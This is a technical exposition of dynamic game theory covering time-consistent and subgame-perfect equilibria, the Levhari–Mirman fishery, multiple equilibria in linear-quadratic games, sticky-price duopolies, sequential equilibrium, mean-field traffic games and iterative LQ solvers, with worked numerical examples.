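A two-stage version shows the effect. Debt starts at 100 and rises by 12 in each stage unless the government cuts it. A government's cost is the sum of the squares of the cuts, plus the square of the gap between final debt and the level it inherited. The first government would like to cut by 8 in each stage, which leaves debt at 108. But the second government inherits 104 and takes that as its target, so it cuts by only 6 and debt ends at 110. It would cut by 6 whatever it inherited. A first government that foresees this cuts by 9, and debt ends at 109. Measured against its own target of 100, its cost is 198,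 compared with 200 if it doesn't foresee the smaller cut and 192 if it could bind its successor.

In this small example, foresight must help the first government, because the second behaves the same whether or not the first plans ahead. With more governments, foresight also changes what those in between do, so it is not guaranteed to help. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo compute the first government's expected cost in their continuous-time model for a range of penalties for missing the target. The sophisticated strategy has a lower expected cost than the naive one at every penalty in that range, and the gap widens as the penalty grows.

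Their main contribution is a version of the Bellman equation for such problems. Because each government judges the future by its own target, the equation tracks how the same future would be evaluated under other targets, in addition to the ordinary cost-to-go. It also adds terms for the effect of switching between targets. Earlier work had mostly shown that a smooth enough solution to such equations gives an equilibrium. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo also prove the converse, that under certain smoothness conditions every equilibrium solves their equations. Present bias and other changes over time become a special case if the date is included in the state. They prove that the solution is unique under conditions that exclude their debt example, where uniqueness remains an open question.

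Other recent work extends the method to new kinds of decisions and to several players. *Equilibria for Time-inconsistent Regular-singular Control Problems with Non-exponential Discount* (2026) allows actions that move the state in sudden jumps as well as gradually. *Variance strikes back* (2025) studies N players whose preferences are inconsistent over time. Each player's strategy must be both a best reply to the other players' strategies and one that the player's later selves are willing to carry out.

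## Games with no last stage

Countries that share a fishery have no final season to plan for, and most firms have no date when they expect to stop competing. Backward induction starts from the last stage, so it can't be applied directly to such games. But if the costs and the state equation are the same at every stage, the game that remains at the next stage differs from the current one only in its starting state. We can therefore look for a stationary feedback equilibrium, in which each player's rule depends on the state but not on the stage.

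One way to find such an equilibrium is to solve the Bellman equations with the same cost-to-go on both sides. If b is the discount factor, player 1's equation is

V1(x) = min over u of [ g1(x, u, v\*) + bV1(f(x, u, v\*)) ],

and player 2's has the same form. We usually guess the form of V1 and V2 and solve for the coefficients. The other way is to solve the game with T stages, let T grow, and see whether the rules for the first stage settle down.

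### What to check besides the equations

A solution of the Bellman equations is not always an equilibrium. If player 2 keeps to the rule v\*, the equation implies that for any plan player 1 might follow,

V1(x0) ≤ discounted cost of the first T stages + b^T V1(x_T),

with equality for player 1's proposed rule. For V1 to be the true cost of that rule, the last term must vanish as T grows. It must also vanish under every other plan with a finite cost, or one of those plans might be cheaper.

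Suppose a single player controls x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u_k, with a cost of u² at each stage and no discounting. The function V(x) = 3x² solves the Bellman equation, with the rule u = −3x/2. But the player can achieve zero total cost by choosing u = 0 at every stage, so the true cost-to-go is zero, which also solves the equation. Under this choice the state doubles at every stage and V quadruples, so V does not tend to zero as the usual proof of optimality requires. Taking the limit of finite games does not determine which solution is correct, because the limit depends on the terminal cost. It is zero if there is no terminal cost, and 3x² if the terminal cost is any positive multiple of the final state squared.

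*Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games* (Salizzoni, Hall and Kamgarpour, 2025) avoids this problem by assuming that every nonzero state adds to every player's cost. A plan that lets the state grow too fast then has an infinite cost. *On Finite-Horizon Approximation of an Infinite-Horizon Feedback Nash Equilibrium* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) considers only deviations that bring the state back to zero. By that standard, u = −3x/2 would pass, because it has the lowest cost of any rule that brings the state back to zero.

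The rule must also not depend on the initial state, which Buratto gives as the condition for a Markovian equilibrium of an endless game to be subgame perfect. A game restarted at stage 50 from state x is identical to one that begins in state x, so a single rule that is an equilibrium from every initial state is strongly time consistent. If each initial state requires a different rule, the rules may all fail to be strongly time consistent.

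### A fishery shared by two countries

Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, study two countries that fish the same stock. Each season they catch c1 and c2 from a stock x, and the fish they leave grow into the next season's stock, (x − c1 − c2)^a, where a is between 0 and 1. Each country's utility in a season is the logarithm of its catch, discounted by a factor of b per season.

We can guess that the value of a stock x to either country is A log x + B. If both countries catch fixed shares, a higher stock raises log x today and raises the logarithm of the next stock by a times as much. Hence A = 1 + abA, or A = 1/(1 − ab). Country 1 therefore maximizes

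log c1 + (ab/(1 − ab)) log(x − c1 − c2),

leaving out a constant. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.9, the second logarithm has a weight of 9/11, so country 1 divides whatever country 2 does not catch in the ratio 11 to 9 between its own catch and the fish it leaves. Country 2 does the same. Each country thus catches 11/31 of the stock, or 35.5%, and they leave 9/31, or 29%. In general, each catches the share (1 − ab)/(2 − ab).

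To verify the rule from any stock x, let country 2 catch 11x/31. That leaves 20x/31, and country 1 does best to take 11/20 of it, which is also 11x/31. From a stock of 31, each country catches 11, and the remaining 9 become a stock of 3. If disease had first cut the stock to 15.5, each would catch 5.5, and neither would gain by catching more or less.

The condition on the distant future holds too. If both countries follow the rule, the stock approaches 0.29, so its discounted value approaches zero. One country could run the stock down so fast that the discounted value would not approach zero, but that country's catches cannot exceed the stock, so its total utility would be minus infinity.

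Finite games approach the same rule as they get longer. If the countries share the whole stock equally in the last season, each catches 50% of the stock then, 40.8% one season earlier, 37.7% two seasons earlier and 36.4% three seasons earlier. The share approaches 35.5% as the number of remaining seasons grows.

If the countries managed the fishery jointly, they would leave 45% of the stock. The stock would settle at 0.45 instead of 0.29, and each country would eventually catch about 20% more per season. Neither country can achieve this alone, because the other would catch some of the fish it left.

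The fishery also shows why payoffs must be finite. Suppose each country's rule is to take the whole stock, and they split it if both try. If one country changes its rule, it still can't save any fish, so both still get a total utility of minus infinity, and formally neither gains by deviating. Rowat (2007), in *Non-linear strategies in a linear quadratic differential game*, notes the same problem in a pollution game and addresses it by comparing payoffs up to a date T and then letting T grow. This can rank plans even when their total payoffs are infinite.

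Solving the Bellman equations above gives only feedback equilibria. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) studies history-dependent strategies in the same fishery and gives conditions under which the resulting equilibria are efficient. To find all subgame perfect equilibria, economists use a method that *Dynamic Games in Macroeconomics* (Balbus, Reffett and Woźny) calls strategic dynamic programming. It replaces the single cost-to-go at each state with a set of possible payoffs. We start with a set large enough to contain every equilibrium payoff, discard the payoffs that no combination of current actions and later payoffs from the set can support, and repeat until there are no more to discard.

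In *Prices of Anarchy, Information, and Cooperation in Differential Games*, Başar and Zhu (2011) compare feedback and open-loop equilibria in a class of linear-quadratic games with one state variable. When there are many players, their combined cost in the feedback equilibrium is between about 29% lower and about 41% higher than in the open-loop equilibrium.

### How many equilibria a linear-quadratic game can have

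A finite linear-quadratic game with one state variable has a single feedback equilibrium, but an endless one can have several. Suppose the state doubles at each stage unless the players push it back:

x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u_k + v_k.

At every stage each player pays x² plus twice the square of their own effort, without discounting. Three pairs of linear rules are equilibria.

| Player 1's rule | Player 2's rule | Next state | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost |
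|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.74x | −0.74x | 0.52x | 2.87x² | 2.87x² |
| −x | −0.5x | 0.5x | 4x² | 2x² |
| −0.5x | −x | 0.5x | 2x² | 4x² |

To check the second row, suppose player 2 follows −0.5x. Player 1 then minimizes x² + 2u² + 4(1.5x + u)², which gives u = −x and a cost of 4x². If player 1 follows −x, player 2 minimizes x² + 2v² + 2(x + v)², which gives v = −0.5x and a cost of 2x². Both calculations hold for every x, so the equilibrium is strongly time consistent. The other two equilibria are also strongly time consistent, and the players cannot tell from the definition which one to expect.

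There are several equilibria because a player can be content with either a small or a large share of the work. Suppose the players' rules together turn x into zx. A player's rule kx is then a best reply only if

2zk² + 2(1 − z²)k + z = 0.

At z = 0.5 the solutions are −0.5 and −1. If one player chooses −0.5 and the other chooses −1, z is indeed 0.5.

With N players there are 2^N ways to assign small and large shares, and at least one of them is always impossible. Cavalagli, Bemporad and Zanon (2026), in *Characterization and Computation of Feedback Nash Equilibria*, study games with one state variable and linear rules, where there are therefore at most 2^N − 1 equilibria. If the players are identical, there is always exactly one symmetric equilibrium, and there can be up to 2^N − 2 others. Let G be the factor by which the state grows if nobody acts, and σ the weight on the squared state relative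 to squared effort. The maximum number occurs if

|G| ≥ (N − 1)√σ + √(σ + 1/b).

For an even number of players, this condition is also necessary. The proof assumes that one equation has a certain number of solutions, and Cavalagli and colleagues support this assumption with numerical evidence. In the example above, σ is 0.5 and the threshold is about 1.93, so a growth factor of 2 is just enough for three equilibria.

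The number of equilibria rises quickly with more players. For seven identical players with σ = 1, Cavalagli and colleagues find one equilibrium at G = 3.89, 15 at G = 5.28 and 127 at G = 8.06. In 14 of the 15, one player follows a different rule from the other six. Equilibria tend to be fewer when the players' costs differ more.

### Which equilibrium long finite games lead to

A finite game has to end with some cost on the final state, and this cost can determine which equilibrium of the endless game we approach. In the two-player example, let the final costs be P1x² and P2x². Each step backwards multiplies the difference between P1 and P2 by

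8/(P1 + P2 + 2).

If the final costs are equal, the difference stays at zero and the rules approach the symmetric equilibrium. Near that equilibrium P1 + P2 is about 5.73, so any difference grows by about 3.5% with each stage back from the end. If player 1 cares even slightly more than player 2 about the final state, the rules eventually approach −x for player 1 and −0.5x for player 2. This takes dozens of stages, so in a long enough game a tiny difference in final costs makes player 1 do twice as much of the work as player 2 at the start.

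Salizzoni and colleagues prove that every stationary linear equilibrium of an endless game in their class is also the equilibrium of a finite game whose final costs equal that equilibrium's costs-to-go. With final costs of 4x² and 2x², for example, the players use −x and −0.5x at every stage. But we need to know the equilibrium already to choose these costs.

In another two-player game, with a growth factor of 5, Salizzoni and colleagues tried a million combinations of final costs. The recursion always converged to one of two equilibria. The game's third equilibrium was a saddle point, like the symmetric equilibrium above.

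With several state variables, the recursion may not converge. In simulations by Salizzoni and colleagues, it sometimes appears to settle into a cycle, with the rules repeating after a few stages. They prove that any exact cycle is an equilibrium of the endless game, with rules that depend on the stage as well as the state. They have not proved that exact cycles exist, and a slowly drifting sequence can look like one in a simulation. In one simulated example, cycling through five sets of rules brings the state back to zero, but using one of the five at every stage would make the state grow about 3.2-fold per stage.

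This matters for players who look a fixed number of stages ahead, carry out only the first action, and then solve the same finite problem again. They would keep using one set of rules from the cycle. Huang and colleagues give conditions on the costs and the state equation that rule out such cycles when there is no cost on the final state. The finite solutions then converge to one equilibrium of the endless game, even if that game has other equilibria. Each player can look a different number of stages ahead, and the gap between their actual cost and their cost in that equilibrium shrinks geometrically as the shortest horizon grows.

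### Finite costs with an exploding state

An equilibrium can be strongly time consistent and still let the state grow forever. Suppose

x_{k+1} = 2.5x_k + u_k + v_k,

each player pays x² plus three times their squared effort, and the discount factor is 0.25. If both players use the rule −x/2, the state grows by half at every stage. Its square grows by a factor of 2.25, but discounting reduces the weight on it by a factor of 4, so each player's total cost is only 4x².

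The rule is still a best reply from every state. If player 2 follows it, player 1 minimizes

x² + 3u² + 0.25 × 4(2x + u)²,

and the solution is u = −x/2. Player 1 could stop the growth, but would have to pay for the effort now, while most of the benefit would come later.

With a discount factor b, costs are finite if the state is multiplied by a factor of less than 1/√b at each stage, but the state returns to zero only if that factor is less than 1. Cavalagli and colleagues count both kinds of equilibrium in a game with seven players. At b = 0.1, there are 11 equilibria with finite costs, and the state explodes in all of them. At b = 0.5, the state returns to zero in 94 of 119 equilibria, and from b = 0.6 upwards it does so in all they find. They also prove that an equilibrium is stable if one player has σ greater than (1 − b)²/(4b²) and that player's rule comes from one of the two branches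 of solutions to the best-reply condition.

### Nonlinear rules in a duopoly

Endless games may also have nonlinear feedback equilibria. Economists became interested in these through a model by Fershtman and Kamien (1987), in *Dynamic Duopolistic Competition with Sticky Prices*. Two firms sell the same good, and its price adjusts gradually to their outputs. For example, let

dp/dt = s(100 − u − v − p),

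where p is the price, u and v are the outputs, and s is the speed of adjustment. Producing u costs a firm u²/2.

Fershtman and Kamien find that as adjustment becomes instantaneous, the open-loop price approaches the Cournot price, which results if the firms choose their outputs once and simultaneously. The price under linear feedback rules approaches a lower level, 43.7 rather than 50 in the example. With a linear rule, a firm produces less when the price falls, so its rival can gain market share by expanding and pushing the price down. Because both firms try this, they both earn less.

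Mino and Tsutsui (1990), in *Nonlinear strategies in dynamic duopolistic competition with sticky prices*, found a continuum of other solutions. If both firms use the same rule u(p) and the price adjusts very quickly compared with the rate at which they discount profits, the Bellman equation reduces to

du/dp = (100 − 2p)/(100 − 3u).

This equation fixes the slope of the rule at each point but not its overall height. In a game that ends, the value of the final price would settle the height. Here it remains free, and the solutions are the curves

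1.5(u − 100/3)² = (p − 50)² + K

for different values of K. With K = 0 we get the linear rule. With K = 151 the firms can sustain a price of 55.

| | Long-run price | Output per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear feedback rule | 43.7 | 28.2 | 833 |
| Cournot and open-loop | 50 | 25 | 938 |
| Curved rule with K = 151 | 55 | 22.5 | 984 |
| Highest joint profit | 60 | 20 | 1,000 |

Near a price of 55, the curved rule has a firm produce more when the price falls. If one firm expands, the price drops and its rival expands too, which discourages the first firm from expanding. Other values of K give long-run prices from 43.7 to just below 60, so the firms can come close to full collusion without remembering the past. The slope of player 1's rule had a similar effect in the two-stage game, but off-path actions there could be empty threats. Here the rule also satisfies the Bellman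 equation at nearby off-path prices.

### Rules that work from only some states

The curved rule fails at high prices. Above 65, it has the firms produce so little that the price keeps rising. At 88.9 they stop producing, and the price then approaches 100. If the game starts at 70, a firm that follows the rule eventually earns nothing. If it produced 15.8 instead, while its rival followed the rule and produced 14.2, the price would stay at 70 and the firm would earn about 983 in every period. The rule is therefore not an equilibrium from 70.

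This cannot be seen from the Bellman equation alone. Once both firms have stopped producing, its solution is a multiple of (100 − p)^(−r/s), where r is the discount rate. The gap between the price and 100 shrinks at rate s, so this supposed value grows at rate r and exactly offsets the discounting. The solution includes profits that the firms keep postponing and never receive, so it fails the condition on the distant future.

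Rowat objects that Mino and Tsutsui assess each rule only over its own range of states. This leaves out deviations that take the state outside that range, which a player might prefer. In the example, a price ceiling below 65 would solve the problem, because the rule would then be an equilibrium from every price that could occur. Without a ceiling, it is an equilibrium from only some initial prices, so it is not strongly time consistent.

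Rowat's own model has two countries that emit greenhouse gases. Each has a preferred level of production and a preferred stock of gases in the atmosphere, and neither emissions nor the stock can be negative. Rowat requires every rule to cover every possible stock. The linear rule, cut off at zero emissions, always meets this requirement. A nonlinear rule can meet it only if its curve does not give negative emissions when the stock is zero. Otherwise, at some low stocks, both countries would emit nothing while the stock fell even further below the level they prefer, and either could gain by emitting a little.

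Some versions of the model have a continuum of nonlinear equilibria. These equilibria lead to lower long-run stocks than the linear rule and can be closer to what the countries would choose jointly. They survive more easily when the countries are more patient, though in some cases even perfect patience is not enough. If Rowat removes the lower limits on emissions and the stock, this nonlinear family disappears and only the linear equilibrium remains.

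## Games in which players do not see the whole state

Restarting the game from a given state works as a test only if the players can tell which state they are in. A player who sees the state only partly, or with error, has to act on a belief about it, and that belief depends on what the player thinks the others did earlier.

### A threat that subgame perfection misses

Suppose that in the two-stage game player 2 can choose only −4, −2 or 0. Player 1 never sees x1 and learns only whether player 2 made the full effort of −4.

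Player 1 can still make a threat by choosing u0 = −1, responding to full effort (−4) with the best action, −x1/2, and responding to anything less with u1 = 5. Player 2's cost is then 17 at full effort, 85 at −2 and 121 at 0, so player 2 chooses −4. Player 1's best reply to −4 is u0 = u1 = −1, as in the threat equilibrium, so these strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

After less than full effort, x1 is either 4 or 6, and player 1 cannot tell which, so no subgame starts there. The only smaller subgames start after full effort, and player 1 acts optimally in them. The equilibrium is therefore subgame perfect, even though the threat is empty.

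Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 2*, slides for an MIT course, that most games with hidden information have few proper subgames (subgames smaller than the whole game). Subgame perfection therefore rules out very little in these games.

But player 1 still has a best action after less than full effort, and it depends on the probability q that player 1 assigns to player 2 having done nothing. The expected value of x1 is 4 + 2q, so player 1's best action is −(2 + q). This lies between −2 and −3 whatever q is, so no belief can justify choosing 5. Once player 2 realizes this, player 2's cost from choosing −2 is at most 8 instead of 17, and the equilibrium no longer holds.

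### Sequential equilibrium

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, built a general definition on this kind of reasoning. A sequential equilibrium specifies a belief as well as an action for every point at which a player may have to move. It has to meet two conditions:

- Sequential rationality: from each such point onwards, the player's strategy is the best available, given the player's belief and the other players' strategies.
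- Consistency: the beliefs are the limit of those that Bayes' rule gives when players tremble, as in Selten's theory, and the probability of a tremble goes to zero.

On the equilibrium path, Bayes' rule gives the beliefs. Off the path, it would require dividing by zero, which the trembles avoid. If player 2 slips to −2 and to 0 equally often, q is 1/2 and player 1 should choose −2.5. The definition also allows one slip to be much more common than the other, so it permits any q here.

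In other games, consistency is more restrictive. Slips at different points are independent, so a player's surprising move cannot reveal something that player does not know. If player 1 has not seen x0, player 2 learns nothing about x0 from an unexpected u0. All players must also agree on how likely each slip is. Manea (2010), in *14.126 Game Theory*, reports the objection that players have no obvious reason to share a theory about something that was not supposed to happen. The usual reply is that equilibrium analysis already assumes that players agree about each other's strategies.

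Every finite game has a sequential equilibrium, and every sequential equilibrium is subgame perfect. The definition requires finitely many actions, so it does not cover the original two-stage game. Wolitzky cites a 2020 paper by Myerson and Reny that extends the definition to infinite games.

Sometimes a belief that nobody ever tests holds the equilibrium together. In an example from KTH's *Sequential equilibrium*, a set of lecture notes, player 1 can stop at once, which gives both players 2, or continue by choosing A or B. Player 2 sees only that player 1 has continued, and goes left or right. The payoffs to players 1 and 2 are:

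| | Player 2 goes left | Player 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chose A | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Player 1 chose B | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Player 2 should go left only if the probability of A is at most 1/2. But if player 2 were certain to go left, player 1 would choose A and get 3. In equilibrium, player 1 stops because player 2 believes A is at least as likely as B and would go right often enough to make continuing unattractive.

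### Why this is weaker than strong time consistency

The game with three effort levels has a sequential equilibrium in which player 2 chooses −2 and player 1 chooses −5/3 in each stage. The final state is 5/3, and the costs are 8.33 for player 1 and 6.78 for player 2. If player 2 did nothing, player 1 would not notice, so the state would end at 11/3 and player 2's cost would be 13.44.

Suppose player 2 deviates from the equilibrium and does nothing. The middle state is then 16/3, but player 1 believes it is 10/3 and still chooses −5/3. Player 1 reasons correctly from the available information but assumes that player 2 followed the equilibrium. Choosing −8/3 would lower player 1's remaining cost by 2, so the equilibrium is not strongly time consistent.

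### Turning a shared belief into the state

In some games we can recover the stronger property by working backwards from beliefs instead of states. Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues (2012), in *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, do this as follows for two players:

1. Divide what each player knows into common information, which both have, and private information, which only that player has.
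2. Replace each player with a fictitious one who sees only the common information. This fictitious player chooses a prescription, which is a rule that assigns an action to everything the real player might know privately.
3. Use the common information to compute the probability of every combination of the true state and the two players' private information. This shared belief is the new state.
4. Work backwards from every possible belief. At each stage, find prescriptions that are best replies to each other, and record them along with the expected costs-to-go.
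5. Let each real player apply the prescription to their own private information.

The fictitious players have the same information, so they can both compute the new state. Their game has the same Nash equilibria as the original, because choosing a prescription based on common information and then applying it to private information is the same as choosing an action based on both kinds of information.

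In an example from the paper, the state is 0 or 1. Player 1 sees the state exactly, and player 2 gets a reading that is wrong one third of the time. After each stage, the players share all their observations and actions. The probability that the next state is 1 is 3/5 if their actions differed. If their actions matched, it is 3/4 after state 0 and 1/2 after state 1. However long the game lasts, the players' shared belief that the state is 1 can take only these three values after the first stage, so each later stage requires solving only three one-stage games.

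In the equilibrium of the two-stage version, each player chooses the opposite of what they see in the first stage. In the last stage, both choose 1 whatever they see. The expected costs are 47/60 for player 1 and 1/3 for player 2. Nayyar and colleagues prove that every finite game meeting their assumptions has such an equilibrium if players can randomize.

Gupta, Nayyar and colleagues (2014), in *Common Information Based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information*, extend the method to linear games with normally distributed noise. One of their examples is a noisy version of the two-stage game. The initial state is random, with mean zero. Player 1 has a measurement a of it and player 2 has a measurement b. Between the stages they share these measurements and their first actions, and player 1 takes a private measurement y of x1. The initial state, the measurement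 errors and the shocks to the state all have variance 1. The shared estimate of x1 is then

m = (a + b)/3 + u0 + v0.

Player 1 moves this estimate 4/7 of the way towards y, and then chooses minus half of the result. Apart from constants, the costs-to-go are m²/2 and m²/4, with the same coefficients as when player 1 could see x1. Working back to the first stage gives u0 = −9a/59 and v0 = −5b/59.

This game also has threat equilibria. Because player 1 learns both b and v0, player 1 can tell whether player 2 chose the prescribed action, and can add λ times any departure from it to u1. Every λ except −59/22 gives a Nash equilibrium. As λ grows, player 1's expected cost falls from 2.14 towards 2.01, while player 2's rises from 1.85 towards 2.20. (Gupta and colleagues give 2.09 and 1.83 as the starting values, but these leave out the cost of first-stage effort.)

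Noise in the state eliminated these threats when player 1 saw only states, but it does not eliminate them here, because player 1 sees v0 itself, which the noise does not affect. Working backwards from every shared belief eliminates them and leaves only λ = 0. The threats also disappear if the players do not share their actions, because the other equilibria depend on player 1's extra information.

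### When the shared belief depends on strategies

The method assumes that the same common information always leads to the same shared belief, whatever strategies the players used before. Nayyar and colleagues call this strategy independence of beliefs. It makes the equilibrium strongly time consistent, with the shared belief in place of the state. Even if the players have departed from their strategies, the common information still leads to the correct belief, and the remaining strategies are an equilibrium from that point on.

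The assumption holds if players share all their observations and actions after one stage, but it can fail if sharing takes longer. It also holds if neither the state nor the information players receive depends on their actions. It fails in the game with three effort levels, where learning that player 2 made less than full effort indicates that player 2 chose −2 if player 2's strategy is to choose −2, and 0 if the strategy is to do nothing.

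Without the assumption, a player can gain an advantage by secretly changing strategy. If player 2 does this while player 1 keeps updating the shared belief as before, player 1's belief becomes wrong. Player 2 knows both the correct belief and the mistaken one player 1 uses, and player 2's best action can depend on both. A strategy based on the shared belief alone may therefore no longer be a best reply, so the shared belief cannot serve as the state. Gupta and colleagues write that each player has an incentive to "deceive" the other.

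The backward calculation is also harder without the assumption, because what the other players infer from an action then depends on the player's whole prescription, including what the player would have done with different private information. Under the assumption, we can find a player's best action separately for each piece of private information.

These problems do not arise in a team, whose members all have the same costs. They can agree on their strategies in advance, and nobody gains by deceiving the others. A Nash equilibrium can also exist when the assumption fails. For example, the noisy two-stage game has exactly one Nash equilibrium when the players do not share their actions.

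### One player who sees only the initial state

Başar uses a mixed game in continuous time to show that a unique equilibrium need not be strongly time consistent. A variant of the two-stage game behaves the same way.

Start the state at 9 to keep the numbers whole, and let player 2 also act in the second stage, adding v1 to the final state at a cost of v1². Player 1 sees x1, but player 2 has to fix v0 and v1 at the start. A shock w with mean zero hits x1 and can move it to any value. The only Nash equilibrium is

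u0 = −2, v0 = −1, v1 = −2, u1 = 1 − x1/2.

Without a shock, the state goes from 9 to 6 to 2. For a general initial state, player 2's second action is −2x0/9 and player 1's rule is u1 = x0/9 − x1/2, so player 1 has to remember x0.

Suppose the shock is 2, so x1 is 8. Player 1 chooses −3, player 2 still chooses −2, and the state ends at 3. Player 2's remaining cost is 9 + 4 = 13, but choosing −2.5 would have reduced it to 12.5. Player 2's fixed action of −2 is best only at x1 = 6, so the equilibrium is not strongly time consistent. For a shock of w, the loss is w²/8, which player 2 cannot avoid without seeing x1.

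Başar treats every state as the start of a subgame, as control theorists usually do, and adds that such an equilibrium is not subgame perfect either.

### Very large populations

Outside a few special cases, games in which players have different information are extremely hard to solve. Başar explains that each player has to guess what the others know and what they have guessed, which leads to an infinite regress. The plenary's solution for large populations is the mean-field approach, which replaces the many other players with their distribution across states. A single player is too small to affect the distribution, so each player takes it as given and solves an ordinary control problem. A mean-field equilibrium is a strategy that is optimal given how the distribution changes over time, and that produces those changes when everyone follows it.

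The usual way to find an equilibrium is to solve two equations together. A Bellman or Hamilton-Jacobi equation, solved backwards from the end of the game, gives the best strategy for a predicted sequence of distributions. A second equation, solved forwards from the initial distribution, gives the sequence that this strategy produces. In equilibrium, the predicted sequence is the same as the one produced.

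The resulting strategy covers every state an individual player might be in, but only one distribution of players at each time. A driver who takes a wrong turn can still rely on it, but if an accident diverts thousands of drivers, it may no longer be optimal for anyone.

For example, suppose everyone north of a river has to cross a bridge, while drivers in the south can choose between the bridge and a detour that takes 6 minutes. Crossing takes 6 minutes if 60% of all drivers use the bridge, and 1 minute more for every further 10%. If 40% of drivers are in the north, as predicted, then one third of those in the south also use the bridge, and both routes take 6 minutes. Now suppose a road closure leaves 55% in the north. If one third of southern drivers still use the bridge, it carries 70% of all drivers and crossing takes 7 minutes, so a southern driver would do better to take the detour.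 In the new equilibrium, only one ninth of southern drivers use the bridge.

*Linearly Solvable Mean-Field Traffic Routing Games* (Tanaka, Nekouei and colleagues, 2019) extends weak and strong time consistency to mean-field games, with the distribution of players in place of the state. The usual equilibrium is in general only weakly time consistent, because if the distribution changes unexpectedly, we have to solve the equations for the value function and the distribution again.

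### Strategies for every distribution

The direct remedy is to make the distribution part of the state. In the bridge example, if a share n of all drivers is in the north, then drivers in the south should use the bridge with probability (0.6 − n)/(1 − n), or never if n is above 0.6. This rule gives a probability of one third at n = 0.4 and one ninth at n = 0.55, so nobody has to solve the game again after the closure.

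To find such rules in games with more stages, let U_k(x, m) be the cost-to-go of a player in state x when the population has distribution m. Working backwards means solving

U_k(x, m) = min over u of [ g_k(x, u, m) + U_{k+1}(f_k(x, u, m), m′) ],

where m′ is the next distribution if everyone else follows the equilibrium rule at m. The rule must also be the one that attains the minimum. In continuous time, this becomes the master equation. It resembles a Hamilton-Jacobi equation with an extra term for how the player's cost-to-go changes as the population moves. If we can solve it for every distribution, the resulting strategy is strongly time consistent. It also allows for shocks that hit the whole population, which make the future distribution impossible to predict at the start.

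The difficulty is the number of possible distributions. With ten locations and shares rounded to the nearest 10%, there are already 92,378. If the players' states vary continuously, the distribution has infinitely many dimensions.

### A toll that makes the distribution irrelevant

Tanaka and colleagues avoid this difficulty with a particular toll. In their model, drivers move through a road network one intersection at a time. Driving from intersection i to intersection j has a fixed cost C_ij, and the traffic authority adds a toll. If Q_ij is the share of drivers at i who choose the road to j, and R_ij is the authority's target for that share, then the toll in a very large population is

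α log(Q_ij/R_ij),

where α sets how strong the toll is. Drivers pay if the road is more popular than intended, and receive money if it is less popular.

The toll depends on how the drivers at an intersection divide among the roads out of it, but not on how many drivers are there. The distribution of drivers across the network therefore drops out of the calculation. Starting from φ = 1 everywhere at the end, we can work backwards with

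φ_t(i) = Σ_j R_ij exp(−C_ij/α) φ_{t+1}(j),

and the equilibrium share of drivers who go from i to j is

Q_ij = R_ij exp(−C_ij/α) φ_{t+1}(j)/φ_t(i).

Finding the equilibrium requires no forward equation. If an accident puts twice as many drivers at an intersection as expected, the best way for them to divide among the roads stays the same, so the equilibrium is strongly time consistent. If the toll depended on the total number of cars on each road, as the crossing time does in the bridge example, the distribution of drivers would matter again.

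In one example, drivers choose among three routes with travel costs of 2, 1 and 3. The targets are equal and α is 1. In equilibrium, 24.5% of drivers take the first route, 66.5% the second and 9% the third. The tolls are −0.31, 0.69 and −1.31, so every route costs 1.69 in total.

All routes cost the same, so no driver loses by switching, and it is unclear why drivers would keep to these shares. Tanaka and colleagues simulate drivers who repeat the trip every day, each choosing the cheapest route based on how often the others have taken each route so far. With 200 drivers, the shares settle very close to the mean-field equilibrium, but with 20, a visible gap remains. The paper does not prove that the gap disappears as the number of drivers grows.

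## Strategies found by computer

Working backwards means solving a one-stage game in every state, which is impossible if there are too many states. A game between two cars, for example, has ten variables, because each car is described by its position (two numbers), heading, front wheel angle and speed. With ten values for each variable, every stage has ten billion states.

Computers can still find strategies for these games by concentrating on some states, such as those near one predicted path or those that simulated play reaches repeatedly. The strategies may be far from optimal in other states, so strong time consistency holds only in part.

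### Solving the game near one path

Linear-quadratic games are easy to solve even with many state variables. An iterative linear-quadratic solver uses this by replacing the game with a linear-quadratic one that resembles it near a guessed path, and then improving the guess:

1. Start with any strategies and compute the path they produce.
2. Around each point on the path, approximate the state equation by a linear one and the costs by quadratic ones.
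3. Solve this linear-quadratic game backwards, which gives each player a linear feedback rule at each stage.
4. Move the strategies part or all of the way to these rules, compute the new path, and repeat until the path stops changing.

*Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* (Li, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) builds on a solver of this kind, ILQGames, to infer players' objectives from their movements. The work per round grows with the cube of the number of state variables. Doubling the number of variables therefore multiplies the work by about eight, whereas on a grid the same doubling squares the number of states.

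The last stage of the two-stage game shows the method at work if player 1's final cost is x2⁴ instead of x2². From x1 = 3, start with the guess u1 = 0. Successive rounds give −0.98, −1.59, −1.90 and −1.99, and approach the best action, −2. The solver also returns a rule for nearby states,

u1 = −2 − (6/7)(x1 − 3).

| State x1 | Best action | Action under the rule | Loss under the rule | Loss if u1 is fixed at −2 |
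|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.5 | −2.433 | −2.429 | 0.0001 | 1.85 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 20 |
| 18 | −16 | −14.86 | 46.3 | 65,268 |

The rule is almost perfect near the path, but at x1 = 0 it makes player 1 push the state away from zero, when the state should stay there.

The slope of the rule is exact in this example, but in longer games with several players it is usually approximate, because the solver treats everyone's later rules as straight lines. The approximation also affects the path, since each player's choice depends on how strongly the others will react to the state. The solver may therefore return strategies that are only close to an equilibrium.

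### A local version of the property

In *Back to the Future*, Anthony, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) define local strong time consistency for such solutions. A strategy has this property if, for any tolerance ε > 0, the rest of the strategy costs at most ε more than any similar strategy when play continues from any state close enough to the path. They prove that the strategies from their solver have this property if those strategies form a local feedback equilibrium.

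The definition is weak. If the strategy is optimal on the path and costs vary smoothly, a small enough displacement can cause only a small loss. Even the threat equilibrium of the two-stage game satisfies the definition, because a displacement of w causes player 1 a loss of 24.5w², which is below any given ε if w is small enough.

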